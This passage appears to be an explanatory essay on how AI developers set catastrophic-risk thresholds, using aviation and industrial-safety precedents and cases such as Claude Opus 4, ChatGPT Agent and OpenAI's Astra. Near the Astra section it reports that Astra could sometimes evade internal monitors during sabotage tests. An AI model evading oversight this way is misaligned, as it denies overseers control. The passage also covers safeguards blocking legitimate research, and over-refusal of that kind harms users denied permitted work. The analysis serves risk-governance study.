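The model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most one in 20,000 in absolute terms. If the chance without the model would have been one in 1,000, this limit allows a relative increase of 5%, but if it would have been one in 10, the limit allows only 0.05%. Koessler and colleagues insist on absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

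The same limit shows how good the safeguards need to be. If they keep 99 of every 100 attackers from getting any useful help, the model underneath can add up to 0.005 to an attempt's chance of success, or one in 200. A company could then write its capability thresholds accordingly. Below one in 20,000 it would need no special safeguards, between that and one in 200 it would need safeguards that stop 99% of attackers, and above one in 200 it would need better ones. (Whether any test could detect such small increases is a separate problem.)

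If the experts were wrong and there are 200 serious attempts a year, the limit on u should have been 0.000005. A model that only just met the old limit would add 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century instead of one a millennium. If there are only two attempts a year, the limit should have been 0.0005, and the company may have held back a useful model unnecessarily. A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts causes a tenfold error in the limit.

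No company is well placed to get that number right, because developers know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how competent those people are.

The calculation also leaves out people who would try to cause a catastrophe only because the model exists. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds without a model's help. If the model's existence leads to one more attempt every ten years, that adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 catastrophes a year, which uses up the whole allowance even if the model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

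A limit must also specify what it covers. If ten developers may each add a risk of 0.001, together they may add 0.01. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each of 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same.

### How older industries scale failure rates and evidence

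The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures of an airliner's systems by how bad their effects would be. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more evidence the manufacturer has to supply. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists the current classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
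| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 | Review of the design and installation |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgment and the record of similar systems may be enough |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Very thorough assessment |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Very thorough assessment, and no single failure may be able to cause it |

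The figure of one in a billion came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, so they wanted all such failures together to be rarer than one in 10 million hours. Checking that total proved too laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours. The AI calculation above uses the same method, dividing a tolerated total by an assumed number of chances to go wrong.

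Software doesn't fit this scheme well, because mistakes in code don't cause failures at a known rate the way worn parts do. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers rely instead on a disciplined development process, with more discipline required when a failure could be more severe. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require meeting more objectives and more independent checking, but none of them assigns the software a failure rate.

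A frontier AI model is much more like that software than like a hydraulic pump. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for demanding more evidence when the stakes are higher, but not for thinking that anyone could show a model's failure rate to be one in a billion.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, has four safety integrity levels. Each step up cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures about tenfold and calls for more rigorous design and checking.

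Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses two limits for risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

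This duty addresses a common worry about numerical limits, that companies will treat them as targets and stop improving once they meet them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces the duty to two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why haven't you done it? The required disproportion between cost and benefit rises with the risk. For risks near the bottom of the zone, operators had to spend at least as much as the benefit was worth. For risks near the top, the guidance mentions a suggested figure of ten times that value. At its 2008 value of £1.65 million for preventing one death, that would be £16.5 million.

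HSE also expected more detailed evidence as the risk rose, from a description in words when the risk was low to a full numerical analysis when it approached the unacceptable level.

Regulators disagree about how much stricter the limit on an accident's probability should become as the number of deaths rises. HSE regards an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if a major industrial site would have one more often than once in 5,000 years. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as HSE's guidance to inspectors assumed, an accident killing 1,000 would be intolerable above once in 100,000 years. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear regulator's limit is one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and falls with the square of the number of deaths, which makes it one in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths. HSE noted that research had questioned building extra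 aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and preferred to count expected deaths. The choice of rule would matter a great deal for AI, where people worry about millions of deaths. Going from 1,000 deaths to a million makes the limit 1,000 times stricter under a proportional rule and a million times stricter under the Dutch rule.

### Grading the evidence by its consequences

Two newer schemes leave out the failure rate and scale only the evidence. One is the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), for companies that use an AI model to produce evidence about a drug. It combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model as opposed to other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be.

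In the FDA's first example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks images of vials to confirm that each holds the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria and more documentation for high-risk models, but it doesn't say how much stricter the criteria should be.

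The idea of influence also applies to releasing AI models. A safety test needs to be much better if the whole decision depends on it than if it is one of several independent checks. A company can therefore meet a higher standard either by improving a test or by relying on it less.

The other scheme grades outside audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far one can trust an auditor's conclusions.

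| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, company records and staff | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
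| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Assurance levels specify how thoroughly somebody has to check a company and how confident they must be in their findings. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be very sure that its safeguards are terrible. In principle, the levels complement a risk limit, which specifies how rare a catastrophe must be but not how confident anyone must be that the limit is met.

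But the levels have no probabilities attached. An AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true", which could mean 90% or 99.9%. The column on what auditors could miss is more useful. An AAL-1 audit might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, and the reader would know that better testers might still find such evidence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but otherwise decline to say which stakes call for which level. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4, the highest level, infeasible, so nobody could yet provide that much assurance for a model dangerous enough to need it. They thought both levels might be ready during 2027 with heavy investment.

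### Guesswork, false precision and politics

The most serious objection to setting numbers first is that the inputs are guesses. Koessler and colleagues agree that this is the main limitation. There have been few incidents to learn from, the likelihood of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any field, and nobody understands very well how AI models work or why they fail.

The Concorde figures also began as guesses, but airliners have since flown for decades, and the FAA says it has kept the old values because safety in service has remained acceptable. No one can check a limit on AI catastrophes that way unless some occur. Data on near misses and smaller harms would help only if the smaller harms have similar causes to the large ones.

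A better reply is that leaving out the number doesn't remove the guesses. A company that calls a risk "acceptable" has still assumed something about how many people will try to misuse its model and how often they will succeed. If it writes those assumptions down, somebody at an intelligence agency can say that 20 attempts a year is far too low. This is a good argument for publishing the calculation but a much weaker one for letting it decide a release, which seems to be why Koessler and colleagues stop short of recommending that.

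Numerical estimates can also suggest false precision. A figure like 0.00005 looks like a measurement even if it is based on guesses, which a company under pressure could adjust until the result fell just below the limit. Koessler and colleagues worry that such an estimate would gain a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to involve more outsiders. Different people could also estimate different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring an agent and releasing it, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

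Experienced regulators don't treat their numbers as precise. The FAA may accept a result up to three times its one-in-a-billion figure, and says that meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. HSE calls its limits guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense, and admits that they "rarely bite". In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still acted, because some landlords were endangering tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the British risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that people still misuse the limits.

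The last objection is that choosing the limit is a political act. It is, and the choice can matter more than any of the guesses. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different regulators apply to accidents killing 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British body deemed anything above one in 10,000 a year unacceptable. For tunnels and fixed installations, the Swiss environment office set the limit at one in a billion. With 20 attempts a year, an AI model could add one success in 200,000 attempts under the British limit and one in 20 billion under the Swiss limit. Getting the number of attempts wrong by a factor of ten is minor compared with the 100,000-fold difference between the two limits. Neither was meant for a technology used all over the world, and a fair limit for AI might be higher because the benefits are larger, though somebody would have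 to decide that too.

None of this is a reason to leave the choice to the companies, which now make it without saying so. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives. HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 people is a precedent. It goes back to a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to people living nearby just tolerable. Those people could at least vote for the Parliament that debated the risk, but a frontier model can contribute to harm in any country, and no single parliament represents everyone exposed to it.

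## The view that danger should be presumed when it cannot be ruled out

To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, an AI company needs figures it doesn't have, such as how many people will try to cause one. But if tests show that a model barely raises an attempt's chance of success, the model adds almost nothing to the risk, whether there are two attempts a year or 2,000. This leaves aside people who try only because the model emboldens them.

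This is the main reason for using ability as a stand-in for risk, but ability is much more useful for ruling out risk than for establishing it. A model that lacks a dangerous ability is safe in that respect, while one that has it may still do no harm, because attackers also need materials, practical skills and a reason to attack. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) similarly argue that a low score on tests for biological weapons is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

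When results are ambiguous, a company could carry on as before until someone shows that the model is dangerous, or it could add safeguards until someone shows that it isn't. Anthropic's policies of 2024 and 2025 required the second approach.

### Who has to show what

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required staff to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It would add the required safeguards and check that the model didn't need the next level of protection.

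The case had four parts. Staff had to identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model, and give strong test evidence that it lacked the skills needed for them. They also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from it, and forecast how much its scores might improve before the next full tests. They had to test versions without the usual safety training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

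This rule demands much less evidence for adding safeguards than for leaving them off, which can be reasonable. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, and that they would prevent all of it. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 1,000. A company that starts with an estimate of 5% should add them even without running any tests. To leave them off, it would need evidence about 53 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Real safeguards prevent only part of the harm, which raises the threshold, but the imbalance remains as long as they cost little compared with the harm they prevent.

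The rule also makes the developer bear the consequences of its own ignorance. If its tests are poor, it can't rule much out, so it has to add safeguards that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary. Under the opposite rule, a developer that never looked for danger would never have to act. But Anthropic didn't specify how sure it had to be. A model passed a full assessment if it was "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and "unlikely" could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

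### Warning scores and buffers

In practice the rule needs two thresholds, a dangerous level of ability and a lower test score that serves as a warning. Anthropic staff often called these the red line and the yellow line, according to a member of its alignment stress-testing team in a public discussion of the 2024 policy. A model crosses the yellow line when testers can no longer rule out that it has crossed the red one, and that alone should trigger the stronger safeguards. One early yellow line, for the ability to act autonomously, was a 50% success rate on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted as a success if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts.

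There has to be a buffer between the score that rules out a dangerous ability and the score that indicates it. Testers may bring out less ability than a determined attacker would, and the model may improve after the tests as people find better prompts and tools or train it further. The score itself is also uncertain. In a 2025 virology test, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and one above 80% as indicating it. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers miss 10 points of ability, new tools add 15 points before the next tests, and random error accounts for another 5. A model that scores 50% today could then perform at 80% in an attacker's hands, so the lower threshold can't be higher than 50%. If tools improve twice as fast, that threshold has to drop to 35%, and more harmless models will exceed it.

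Anthropic tested at set intervals to limit how much progress the buffer had to cover. It called for a full assessment after six months of new techniques, or after a model had improved as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would improve it. When a model was just below a threshold, the company could allow less improvement than that until the stronger safeguards were in place.

A buffer between test results and the thresholds can compensate for poor testing. The same staff member admitted that an earlier round of tests had significantly under-elicited the abilities being tested. But the results were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have raised them that high.

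OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly used "indicative thresholds", which were scores set in advance on cheap automated tests. When a model reached one, the company's safety group could ask for slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also promised to start on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

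### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but had not determined that it did.

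The main evidence was in the system card, the report a company publishes on a new model's tests. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

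| Test | Lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and evade screening | Full success for one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

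Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. That was sensible with such small groups. If the people without Claude had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same performance with Claude would have counted as an uplift of 3.15 times. Ho and Berg also noticed that the upper threshold, five times a baseline of 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, so the trial could have ruled out the danger but not confirmed it.

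The other results were mixed. Expert red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4 even though both of its virology scores fell between the lower and upper thresholds. It also considered the uplift result, which was lower, and the red-teamers' finding that the model was similar to its predecessor. This was a fair reading of the evidence, but it means Anthropic did not base the decision on the warning scores alone.

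Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for acting early, which are that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and that it expected to improve them through use. The company also found that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish whether the model has crossed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

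Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in acting, because the tests made the danger plausible. The same results would have supported doing nothing under a rule that required proof of danger.

### ChatGPT Agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

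The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It was the best of the models OpenAI tested at fixing faulty laboratory instructions, but scored below the median expert's 42%. It stood out on ten very hard questions, chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio, that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could be a great help, especially to people with some laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

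None of these results was a dramatic jump, and OpenAI didn't claim otherwise. It argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold, and that several small gains can together push a model over it. This is one of the best arguments for presuming danger, because a company that waits for a clear jump may never act if each model is only slightly better than the last.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence, describing it as a model for other developers.

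### Astra

OpenAI presumed that Astra was dangerous 25 days before confirming it. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It relied on expert judgment and on preliminary tests from the previous few days, and the announcement gave no scores. This evidence was enough for OpenAI to put Astra under stricter security and monitoring. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. On August 18, it said that a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

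In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra had since scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit known software flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this version, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

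Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

These discoveries matter more than the perfect score because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws. To meet it, a model must be able either to exploit such flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The published examples from a browser and an operating system are strong evidence but don't quite establish either ability, so OpenAI must have relied partly on judgment or on unpublished results.

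The finding required safeguards against malicious users and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own, during development and after release. OpenAI had already done much of this work. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, before it announced the finding, and released the model on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced security work.

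This case is good evidence for acting early. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks running a Critical model with less monitoring and looser security, although the break-in had already prompted some new controls. But the presumption established only that Astra needed strong safeguards. Whether the ones OpenAI built were good enough was a separate question. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its rules on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

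### What a false alarm costs

If a company acts on a mere possibility, it will sometimes protect people from a danger that isn't there, and legitimate users bear part of the cost. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed, practical help with a category of biology that includes some work on vaccines and treatments. It also tuned its monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless uses. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the more thorough monitor caught 84% of the dangerous exchanges, but 35% of those it flagged were harmless. (The rate in ordinary use could be quite different.)

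Astra's safeguards can interrupt tasks that have no direct connection to security, especially long ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses in their systems. Restricting a model to prevent its misuse for hacking can therefore leave people more exposed to attacks that exploit unfixed weaknesses.

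Defenders of the approach reply that a company can lift unneeded safeguards later but cannot undo a pandemic. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Companies can also keep safeguards narrow. Kaplan said Anthropic was trying to block only the most destructive misuses, and both companies planned exemptions for vetted users.

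These are good replies when the safeguard is a filter on a small set of biology questions, but they are weaker when it means pausing major training runs and using 20% more computing power for monitoring, as OpenAI did for its most capable models. The case for acting on little evidence depends on the burden of the safeguard being small compared with the harm, so more burdensome safeguards should require stronger evidence.

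It is also hard to learn how often the presumption of danger is wrong, because once the safeguards are working, a company has much less reason to pay for the large human trials that could show they were unnecessary. In a later account, Anthropic still described the Opus 4 decision as precautionary.

### When every new model sets off the alarm

As models improve, more of them cross the warning scores, including any harmless ones. If every dangerous model sets off an alarm but so do 95% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. An alarm is then almost no evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

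Something like this was already happening in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 protections, scored above the expert baseline meant as the warning score on a virology test. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

Tests of whether a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher had the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than rely only on those assessments.

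Defenders of the presumption can answer that if it always triggers safeguards, it has done its job by making them standard. Testers can then turn to the next threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 when it ruled out the more advanced abilities that would have called for ASL-4. (Whether such tests can show that a model lacks an ability is a separate question.) But some of the tests at that level were weaker. One, on creative biology, had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic treated a score similar to the previous model's as only weak evidence of safety.

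Eventually models will pass the highest threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so if Astra's successors are at least as good at hacking, they will all be Critical too. The classification can't distinguish a model slightly better than Astra from one vastly more dangerous. A company then has to judge how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic moved in that direction in February 2026 with a new policy that puts less weight on whether tests can rule an ability in or out, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its model evaluations.

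## The view that a reasoned case should be weighed against benefits and rivals

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but dropped its promise to hold models back until it had built the stronger safeguards required at later thresholds. The new version is based on the view that nobody can specify years ahead which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. On this view, a developer should instead publish its whole argument about the risk for others to criticise, and judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk. It should also consider what other developers are doing, because one company's restraint may protect nobody if its rivals carry on.

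### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would also warn the public. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade governments and rivals to act too. Anthropic says the plan worked for its own safeguards, because the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests at a reasonable cost. The effort to persuade others mostly failed, because models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them.

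Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results aren't enough to argue strongly that it is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

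Suppose, to use invented figures, that all this evidence leaves a 5% chance that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. That is enough to justify a filter on a narrow set of questions, but probably not enough to persuade a legislature to restrict an industry it wants to promote. Another year of testing might move the figure to 3% or 8% without changing either decision.

Two more of Anthropic's reasons are that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards it had sketched for more capable models. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought that would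 undermine the policy.

Another reason, which Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that conclusion could have forced it into very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said that he felt enormous pressure of this kind, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

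Any rule with a severe automatic consequence has this problem, and it gets worse when the results are ambiguous, because they are easier to interpret conveniently. But Anthropic could also have dealt with it by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky argues that the consequence itself was a mistake. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone, on evidence that few outsiders found convincing, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

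OpenAI has since partly tested this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision in August might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking concerns. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release when it knew only that the model might have Critical hacking ability, and still released it on September 3. This shows that a company can survive a short delay based on ambiguous evidence. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company could survive a pause of years, which is how long Karnofsky thinks it might take to protect models from state hackers.

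### What a risk report has to argue

The new policy's main output is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. A system card mostly describes what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. A risk report also has to explain who might cause harm with the models, or how the models might cause harm themselves, and which safeguards are in place to prevent it. It must assess the overall risk, state how much of that risk Anthropic is adding, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

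Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer explains such decisions in a structured way. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to support the change after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used an exception to avoid pausing, but this would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund thought the third option, dropping the promise and explaining why, was the most honest.

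Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and release a model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would. They also say some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding, although the old policy always had an exception. That trust matters when a company publishes an argument about itself, because readers can check the reasoning but often have to take the company's word for the facts.

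*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis works well when the gains and losses are fairly certain, but poorly for harms that nobody can quantify and benefits that belong to the public at large. One alternative, common in planning for climate change and disasters, is to test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. For a model release, that would mean asking what happens if the safeguards are half as good as the company believes, or if ten times as many people try to misuse the model. A risk report could include this test without anyone having to agree on a single probability.

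### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it, given other models and tools. Accurate estimates of the two can support opposite decisions.

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models without effective safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The yearly chance of a certain catastrophe is 1 in 100 with these models available and would be 1 in 1,000 without them. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers switch to one of the other four and the risk stays at 1 in 100, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. Yet together the five have made the catastrophe ten times more likely, and they could undo most of that increase if they all added good safeguards.

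Marginal risk can also mislead when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If six companies each release four models, and every model adds 10% to the existing risk, the risk ends up nearly ten times what it was at the start (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8), even though no single release looks alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic. It also found that some developers compare a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models. A company that can choose its baseline can usually find one that makes its new model look harmless.

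Older industries use comparisons. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. That works because regulators know the safety record of existing trains and a new train can't make the old ones more dangerous. With AI, the existing systems may be unacceptably risky, and nobody has measured how risky they are.

Still, marginal risk is hard to dismiss, because it is the part of the risk that a company's decision would change. In the five-developer example, a company that withdraws its model gives up the benefits and prevents none of the harm. Under the decision rule for releases, counting only marginal risk can greatly reduce the evidence a company needs. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, and the prior chance of danger is 10%. The evidence of safety then needs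 a likelihood ratio of 111. If rivals would cause 99% of that harm anyway, the harm that counts is only ten times the benefit, and a ratio of 1.1 is enough.

But a company that discounts the harm in this way has to discount the benefits too. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, so can doctors, programmers and everyone else. If 99% of the benefits would also exist without the company's model, the required ratio returns to 111. Considering only marginal risk therefore favours release only when the model's benefits are harder to replace than its harms.

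Anthropic does claim a benefit of that kind. According to Williams and Freund, it argues that if it fell behind, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but a company is badly placed to estimate such a benefit, because the estimate amounts to its opinion of itself, and every developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument.

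Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to give the overall risk, so the company can't hide a large overall risk by reporting only a small marginal one. The board and the trust must also approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk, which seems a sensible precaution, although their approval doesn't improve the evidence. To show that its marginal risk is small, a company needs to know how capable its rivals' models are and how well their safeguards work, including for unreleased models. It knows much less about these than about its own models and safeguards.

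### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Companies' policies took competitors into account well before 2026. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

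Williams and Freund explain that Version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has also said it will make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is similar. The old and new rules could in principle lead to the same safeguards, but the starting point matters in practice because a company that does nothing while it waits for information about its rivals used to keep the demanding safeguards and now keeps the more modest ones.

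OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a clause much like Anthropic's old one. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

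The duty to announce the change is valuable because everyone would know that standards were slipping. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. The first tests marginal risk, so any of the five developers in the example could pass it. The last only requires OpenAI to be safer than a competitor it has already judged inadequate. If a rival's filter stops 20% of attacks, a company could weaken its own filter from stopping 99% to stopping 30% and still be safer.

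### OpenAI's training guidelines and GPT-6.1 Astra

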